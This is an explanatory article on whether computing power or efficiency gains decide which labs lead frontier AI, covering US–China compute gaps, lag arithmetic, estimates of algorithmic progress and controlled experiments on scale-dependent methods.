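# Computing Power or Better Algorithms: What Decides Who Leads Frontier AI

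## Computing power, efficiency and how a lead is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A small group of companies, most of them American and several Chinese, builds them using enormous amounts of computing power, or *compute*. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Over the same period, researchers have found ways to reach the same ability with less compute. A developer can therefore improve its models by getting more chips or by using its chips better, and a competitor that cannot get the chips has to rely on better methods.

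Those methods would have to deliver roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a gap of about sevenfold. The gap between companies can be wider. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, Anson Ho reported in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ho also compared two models that reason step by step before they answer, R1 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and o1 from OpenAI. R1 was close behind o1 on some benchmarks, though it took about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch's researchers guess OpenAI used for o1. It remains an open question whether labs can do this repeatedly at the frontier.

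### What compute is and where it goes

AI chips perform vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations on decimal numbers at once. Each is called a *FLOP*, or floating-point operation. Engineers rate a chip by how many FLOP it performs per second and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed 10^25 FLOP, as Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A run of that size would take more than 300 years on a single chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, and about twelve days on ten thousand such chips.

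Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of operations in 8-bit, a low-precision format now common in AI work, by the H100's rate. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

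H100e figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. How fast chips can run a model for users depends heavily on how quickly memory supplies each chip with data and how quickly the chips exchange data with one another. Taking both into account, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is a reasonable unit for comparing stocks of chips, but a poorer guide to how many users a stock can serve.

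Labs spend compute on four things:

- *Experiments*: trial runs that test ideas, most of which never reach a product.
- *Pre-training*: the first, large training stage, on general data.
- *Post-training*: the later stages that shape a model's reasoning and behaviour, often through trial and error on practice problems.
- *Inference*: running the finished model to produce answers.

The final training run for a released model uses a smaller share of a company's compute than outsiders tend to assume. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and finds that the company divided its compute that year about evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took a minority of research and development spending at OpenAI and at the far smaller MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The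 rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can test fewer ideas, train smaller models and run fewer copies of them. It can still run fewer copies even if its best model is as good as the leader's. For this reason, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the American advantage lies in the number of AI workers the country can run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same point about cyberattacks, arguing that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

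### Effective compute

Better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. The common name for this is algorithmic progress, but better data may account for much of it, so *software progress* is the more accurate term. The factor by which a new method cuts the compute requirement is its *compute-efficiency gain*. Following the definition that Epoch AI sets out,

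effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × compute actually used.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods that need only a third of the compute that last year's methods needed. Its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount last year's methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. A rival that uses the same methods with 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the leader's. To catch up without more computing power, the rival would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's, or thirty times as efficient as last year's.

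Treating the efficiency gain as one number is a simplification, because some methods save more on large runs than on small ones. A lab that cannot afford large runs gets less out of those methods.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

People usually measure a lead in time. The follower's *lag* is how many months ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Pilz and colleagues connect lag to compute by pointing out that every efficiency improvement has two effects. The *access effect* lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* raises the performance that any given budget can buy, including the largest one. In their model, a large investor reaches a new capability first and a mid-sized company reaches it later. By the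 time an individual can afford it, the large investor is well beyond it.

A few lines of arithmetic turn this into months. The growth rates are round numbers chosen for illustration. Let both sides' compute grow 4 times a year, and let software progress be worth 3 times a year to both. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year on each side. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is where the leader was when the leader had a tenth of its present effective compute, and at this rate that was

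ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years ago,

or about 11 months. Next year the lag is still 11 months. Fast software progress, shared equally, neither closes the gap nor widens it.

The gap closes only if one of the follower's growth rates exceeds the leader's. If the follower multiplies its software efficiency by 4 each year and the leader by 3, the tenfold gap shrinks by a factor of 4/3 each year and disappears after about eight years (ln 10 / ln(4/3)). To close it in two years, the follower would have to multiply its efficiency by about 9.5 each year while the leader stayed at 3 and copied none of the follower's improvements.

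| Case, starting from a tenfold compute gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 4× and software 3× a year for both sides | Steady lag of 11 months |
| The same, but compute growth slows to 2× a year for both | Steady lag of 15 months |
| The same as the top row, but each new method reaches the follower six months late | Steady lag of 14 months |
| The same as the top row, but the follower has a one-off threefold saving that the leader cannot use | Steady lag of 6 months |
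| The follower's software improves 4× a year, the leader's 3× | Gap closes in 8 years |
| The follower's compute grows 8× a year, the leader's 4×, with shared software | Gap closes in about 3 years |

A fair middle value for compute growth is four times a year. OpenAI's fleet grew at that rate in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Software progress is much harder to estimate, and the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10 times a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. The faster either one grows, the fewer months of lead a tenfold compute advantage represents. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which fits effective compute growing between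 3 and 10 times a year.

If computing power grows more slowly, a follower could fall further behind in months even while its share of the world's chips stays the same. There is some reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it.

An efficiency gain's effect on the lead therefore depends on whether it helps the follower or the leader more, and it may well help the leader more. Pilz and colleagues observe that frontier labs have grown reluctant to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods then spread through leaks, departing employees and independent rediscovery, so the follower gets them late.

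Pilz and colleagues also note that shared gains let followers catch up when performance hits a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget brings no useful improvement on that task, and smaller developers can match the leaders. Followers can catch up this way on any single task that models have more or less solved, but not yet in general ability, because the leaders' models are still improving quickly.

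### Three answers

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says he thinks compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up a tenfold shortfall. Inventing better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute, and the richest labs also pay the most for talent. Richer and poorer labs can copy each other. *Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does favour the follower, and Ho guesses with low confidence that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. He describes his evidence as limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change the answer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also favours compute as the explanation, but it compares the compute available to single projects. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in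 2024 and China 15%. If China pooled most of its share, one Chinese project could hold 10% of world compute, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. At the illustrative rates above, that gap is a lag of two or three months, but *Why America Wins* forecasts three to six. It expects secret methods to help neither side much, because algorithmic secrets leak so easily.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, puts far more weight on ingenuity. He told Patel in April 2026 that Chinese researchers are short of compute and so "they also come up with extremely smart algorithms". He said hardware improves by about 25% a year, while good computer science can still deliver tenfold gains. Huang would like to sell more chips in China, but plenty of people without that interest have said similar things about DeepSeek. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model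 at rock-bottom prices*, suggested that American export controls may have taught Chinese developers to work with scarce chips, and Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* makes the same point. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the gap between the two countries' best models narrowed while the controls tightened. That would be strong evidence for Huang's view if the compute gap had widened over the same period, but Ho's weak guess is that it has not changed much. The economist Noah Smith objected in Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen Dwarkesh debate* that if Chinese labs need workarounds because they lack chips, then chips confer an advantage. Scarcity may also spur less innovation than Huang's argument implies. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that researchers in both countries already look for savings as hard as they can.

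Those who take a longer view emphasize electricity and factories. Huang also argued that a country with abundant energy can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. RAND's analysts estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, with a higher electricity bill and harder engineering. On this view the compute gap eventually closes, as in the last row of the table, without any special efficiency. Patel doubted that China can make enough chips soon and thought the next few years were the critical ones. The dispute is largely about timing, since the AI Futures Project forecasters accept much of the long-run argument and write that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI arrive in the 2030s.

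Some companies are not trying to have the best model. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for its V4-Pro model in April 2026, when OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their competing models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese firms competing on efficiency, on adoption and on building AI into cars, phones and robots, partly because they cannot match American spending on compute. A firm can win many customers this way while its models trail by months. The lag measures leadership at the frontier, which means having the most capable models.

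## How fast efficiency has improved: estimates from past models

How many months of lead a compute gap gives a lab depends on how fast software improves. Researchers have tried to measure that speed from past models. Most conclude that the training compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, but the estimates that Anson Ho gathered for Epoch AI in February 2026 range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

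### Two ways to read the record

One method fixes a level of ability and tracks the least training compute needed to reach it. Suppose a lab's model scores 60% on some test in January 2022 after a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A second lab reaches 60% a year later with 10^24 FLOP, which the analyst ignores because it sets no new low. In January 2024 a third lab needs only 10^23 FLOP. The requirement has fallen eightfold in 24 months, or halved every 8 months, so efficiency has improved about 2.8 times a year.

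The estimate depends heavily on the last data point. If the third lab used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the gain is 2 times a year, and if it used 5 × 10^22, the gain is 4 times a year. Real estimates don't have many more data points than this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method using three older models as the fixed performance level. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months and the compute needed to match DeepMind's Gopher halved every 6.9 months, but for Nvidia's Megatron-LM halving took 14.9 months. Comparing two models released close together can give an absurd estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

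The other method fits a statistical model of performance to compute and date, and Ho and colleagues relied on it for their main result. They began with a known *scaling law*, a formula that relates a language model's error to its size:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from data. To account for software progress, they treat each passing year as if it enlarged both the model and its training text. After t years, N counts as N × e^(gt) and D counts as D × e^(ht). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. In effect, if a later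 model does better than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the researchers attribute the difference to software.

Ho and colleagues collected results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with all the information the formula needs. The models' losses were measured on two long-used collections of text, one of Wikipedia articles and the other the Penn Treebank. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, they estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, the interval widened to between 2 and 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year.

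Ho and colleagues' estimate became the founding one for language models, but it supports the case for efficiency less than its fame suggests. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from software, while the compute that labs used grew roughly a millionfold. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They also warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

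### Whitfill's objection

In the equation above, software quality depends only on the date, which implies that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good methods in 2025. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the estimate changes if some developers had better methods than others.

Estimates of software progress can be biased because labs choose how much to scale after they see how good their methods are. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gain from their methods to the data, and the estimate is too low. If labs with better methods scale less because a modest run is enough to win, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93%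 in the second.

One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit gave a value of about 0.04 for β, the exponent on data, while experiments that scale up a fixed recipe give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduces the yearly gain from a factor of 2.7 to about 12%.

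Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch and suggested one such reason, which is that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which rival scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating for the paper, though he still thinks "several times a year" is reasonable because different approaches all suggest rates that fast. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, since Whitfill's point applies to nearly every estimate based on models labs chose to build. Avoiding the problem requires experiments in which the researcher sets both the method and the amount of compute.

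### Benchmarks and prices

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from what people now want models to do. Benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming, come closer, but each one becomes too easy for new models within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, using the overlap between the tests that different models had taken.

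To estimate how much extra compute improves a model's ability when the software stays the same, they then used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe but differ in size. Averaging the three generations gave software progress of 6× a year. Llama 2 alone gave 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gave 20×, and the full range was 1× to 50×. When they estimated the effect of compute from all models at once, the rate fell to between 2.7× and 3.5× a year. They consider this lower estimate of software progress biased downwards, because the approach attributes some of the gains from better software to compute.

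Other research measures the cost of running models instead of training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gathered archived prices from April 2024 onwards and calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark. For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Some of that fall comes from companies cutting their margins and from cheaper chips, rather than from better software. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models, which should sell close to cost because anyone may host them, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The prices of these models still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The rate varied greatly with ability. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, prices before these adjustments fell by a factor of 31 a year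 for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7 for the lowest.

These savings let a lab short of chips serve more users at a given quality. They do less for its position at the frontier, where the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose over the same period because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length.

### What the numbers measure

Three well-known estimates are close together: the 8-month halving time, the threefold yearly improvement from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about fourfold a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in 2025. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the agreement is a coincidence because each figure measures something different. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he revised the post heavily after readers corrected him, but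 the distinctions he draws are still useful.

Byrnes objects that the 8-month figure mixes new inventions with the growing benefit from old ones. Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, which dates from 2017, and its advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run. If nobody had invented anything after 2018 and labs had only trained bigger Transformers, the statistical method could still have shown software progress every year. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

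A commenter replied that the data include many models from after 2018 with different sizes and dates, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effects of size and date, but granted that the two rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. A few weeks later, Ho largely accepted the point about scale but doubted that it explains everything. Controlled experiments that compare old and new designs at several sizes are a better test of that point.

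Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves some double counting. For example, a company might get 60% of its chips' rated speed in training, then drop to 40% after buying more chips because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60% with better software, that is a 1.5-fold gain, but any estimate that counts the new chips at full value already includes it. Figures that one reader collected suggest that such gains mostly offset the difficulty of scale. Nvidia reached 30% of rated speed on a single chip in 2019, and large training runs between 2022 and 2025 reached 38 to 55%. Other readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be faster than it was a few years ago.

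Byrnes accepts the inference figure and attributes it mainly to distillation. One reader objected that distillation should improve efficiency only once. Byrnes answered that a small model learns more from a better teacher, so each new generation of large models improves the small models trained from it. If he is right, the falling price of a given ability depends on someone continuing to train large models. Smaller labs would still benefit, but they would depend on the leaders' spending.

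### Better data or better algorithms

Ho found the high estimates hard to reconcile with the designs of the models themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, he thinks better data account for much of the gain. Labs once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter them heavily, write synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and pay experts for examples. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs.

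Distillation shows how large the effect can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the method looks like a thirtyfold software gain. Ho is not sure that data explain the gap either, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

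Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These are guesses he chose to show that his account fits. Without hardware, the remaining factors multiply to a 100-fold saving in seven years, or just under 2 times a year.

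Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, compete to train a small model to a set loss in the least time. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses the contest's records to estimate progress of about 1.6 times a year with the data and model size held fixed, which gives a cleaner measure of algorithms alone. The models are tiny by frontier standards, so the estimate would miss methods that help only at larger scale.

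The line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that practice problems for reasoning models were useless until someone invented a way to train on them, and that algorithms generate much of the synthetic data. The distinction still matters in practice to a lab with few chips, because good data cost money or come from a stronger model's outputs, while a published algorithm is free.

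### Why the range is so wide

The estimates vary partly because information is missing. The leading companies rarely disclose training compute, so analysts estimate it from outside, and the worked example showed how far a twofold error can move the result. Benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks, so few models can be compared on any one test. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks. Ho thinks this inflates the rates only slightly, because much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

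Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Developers publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to work out a trend, and most estimates only partly capture its effects. According to earlier work by Ho and a colleague, early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. This is one reason Ho's best guess, which covers all training including post-training, is as high as 10 times a year.

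| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a fixed accuracy in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× |
| The same, with Whitfill's ninefold correction | The same | 1.1× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed score across many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Price of running a model at a fixed score, less hardware gains | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
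| Gundlach, 2026 | Training time for a small model, with data and size fixed | 1.6× | none given |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates in the table measure different things, so averaging them is awkward. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged them anyway to get a single number for a model of automated AI research. Tadepalli gave half the weight to inference prices and split the rest among three training-based estimates, one of them for image recognition. The result was 2.5 times a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher expected rate, 20 times a year, for how quickly cheaper models reach levels that the frontier has already passed.

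Uncertainty about how fast software improves affects the follower's lag less than one might expect. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, compute grows fourfold a year on both sides, and software is shared equally. The follower is then 13 months behind if software improves twofold a year, seven and a half months behind if it improves tenfold, and five months behind if it improves fiftyfold. Even with Whitfill's ninefold correction, the lag is only about 19 months. Uncertainty about who has the better software can affect the lag as much.

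### Who gets the gains

The historical data provide very little evidence about how much labs differ in efficiency. A line through the models that needed the least compute for a given level of performance at each date connects models from different labs, and it falls whether every lab is improving or one lab has found something the others lack. The statistical method assumes that labs do not differ.

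Gaps in efficiency between developers can be large. If the compute estimates are right, GPT-5 had a fivefold advantage over Grok 4, though both came from rich American labs in the same summer. One of Byrnes's readers compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of models that outside groups released in 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, even though it used an older, less efficient balance of model size and data. Byrnes suspects the difference came from the training text, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books as the other groups.

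The same measured rate of improvement is therefore consistent with very different situations. For example, new methods may reach the follower late, or the follower may have ways to save compute that the leader cannot use. Distinguishing these cases would require compute figures for the same labs over several years, which the leading labs do not publish.

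## Do efficiency gains need scale? Controlled experiments

Controlled experiments avoid the selection bias that Whitfill described in estimates from past models. They can also test the assumption behind most of those estimates that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones.

### Why the size of the run matters

A *scale-independent* method improves compute efficiency by the same factor at every size. If it halves the compute needed for a run of 10^18 FLOP, it also halves the compute needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The gain from a *scale-dependent* method changes with the size of the run, usually growing as runs get larger. Researchers describe this gain with a function f(C) instead of a single factor. A model trained with the new method on C / f(C) FLOP is as good as one trained with the old method on C FLOP.

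The difference affects how far behind a follower is. In Byrnes's hypothetical case, labs have invented nothing since 2018 and have only trained bigger Transformers. If the leader's runs grow fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute is ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or 20 months, behind. If new methods had also cut the compute needed threefold a year at every size, the lag would be 11 months. A statistical estimate could show yearly software progress in Byrnes's case, but that progress would not shorten the lag.

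Whether algorithmic progress depends on scale matters more for a lab whose compute isn't growing. If progress were threefold a year regardless of scale, the lab's models would improve as if its chips tripled annually, but in Byrnes's case they would not improve at all.

### Small improvements add up to less than their product

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce in experiments the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They swapped components of a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss on a collection of web text.

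Most of the gains were small. The modern optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.67 over an older one. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range gave a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, a simple operation inside each layer, gave 1.17. Changing how the size of the parameter adjustments varies over the run made less than 5% difference.

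The savings also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the individual results predicts 3.55 times. Across the whole change from the older LSTM design to the modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine. Swapping parts one by one therefore overstates what each contributed. A lab that multiplies published savings together may likewise overstate how much more it can do with its chips.

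The scale-independent improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they did not test, including better data and mixture of experts, they could account for only a 76-fold gain in small models.

### Two changes that pay off in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a leading design for language models before 2017. It reads text in order and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

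Those targets describe weak models. A model with a loss of 5.3 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones, and a loss of 4.4 corresponds to about 80. More important is how quickly loss fell between the targets as compute (C) grew. After the researchers subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Increasing a Transformer's compute tenfold therefore reduces the remaining loss by the same proportion as increasing an LSTM's 10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24-fold, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. Reverting the Transformer's newer components barely changed the slope.

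The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in the advice on how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching, without training new models, as 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24. Nobody knows how many developers followed the older advice, so these figures are estimates of how much compute the error could have wasted.

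Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake survived for two years because it hardly mattered until runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of massive runs. A lab limited to small runs would have had little reason to look, but it could read the answer once DeepMind published it, without doing the massive runs itself.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a notable model in 2023 on their trend line and far smaller than GPT-4. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts the same, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period would be only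 about 20-fold.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. Ho noted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the argument extrapolates across five orders of magnitude or more. Over that distance, small errors in slope become large errors in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP, gave a total above 20,000.

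The finding that the two large changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain, because it held in every one of these tests. But it still depends on the LSTM being about as well tuned as the Transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap.

Results from larger runs support the general direction. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute behind the translation results in the original 2017 Transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10^18, a reduction of more than 20-fold. A larger comparison gave about 50-fold. The trend line from Gundlach and colleagues predicts 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute,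 which is higher than both estimates but close enough to make the trend believable up to about 10^20 FLOP.

Mixture of experts has been tested at a more realistic size. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a fixed twofold saving in compute, a figure taken from earlier studies. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the saving grows with the size of the run. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they predicted a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and compared it with an ordinary model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

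Their result strengthens the case that the largest gains depend on scale, but it also shows that a follower can get most of them at a much smaller scale than the leader's. A run of 10^22 FLOP is a thousandth the size of GPT-4's. Above that size, the formula Tian and colleagues fitted implies that a tenfold larger run raises the advantage by only about a quarter. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore misses a little of the benefit, while a university group training at 10^18 FLOP misses much more.

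### Gains that survive in small models

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago classified well-known methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent and tested several on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three methods they had labelled compute-independent together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. These were layer normalization (a rescaling step), rotary encoding of word order, and FlashAttention (a faster way of running the Transformer's central calculation).

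That drop fits poorly with the label. If the drop continued, these methods would favour small labs over large ones. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and the researchers stopped each run after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the larger model takes about 600,000.

They also tried two methods that they expected to help only at scale. Sparse attention lets each word look back at only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares part of the model's working memory so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Both wasted compute in the smaller model and made roughly no difference in the larger one. The penalty therefore disappeared with scale, but neither method saved training compute at the sizes tested.

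| Change | Gain in the smaller test | Gain in the larger test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 7.9× (loss of 5.3) | 29× (loss of 4.4) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Chinchilla's balance instead of Kaplan's | 1.2× (10^20 FLOP) | 18× (10^24 FLOP) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Three compute-independent methods together | 3.5× (50 million parameters) | 1.8× (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
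| Sparse attention | 0.5× (50 million) | 0.96× (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Multi-query attention | 0.7× (50 million) | 0.93× (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |

A gain below 1 means that the method needed more compute than the baseline.

FLOP counts miss one kind of saving that matters to a lab short of chips. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but makes better use of the chip's fast memory. It saves almost no FLOP, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which frees about a third of the chip-hours.

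Better data may be the largest source of efficiency gains for small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and improvements in model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Data and recipes together improved efficiency by about 1.6 times a year, roughly half of Ho and colleagues' historical estimate.

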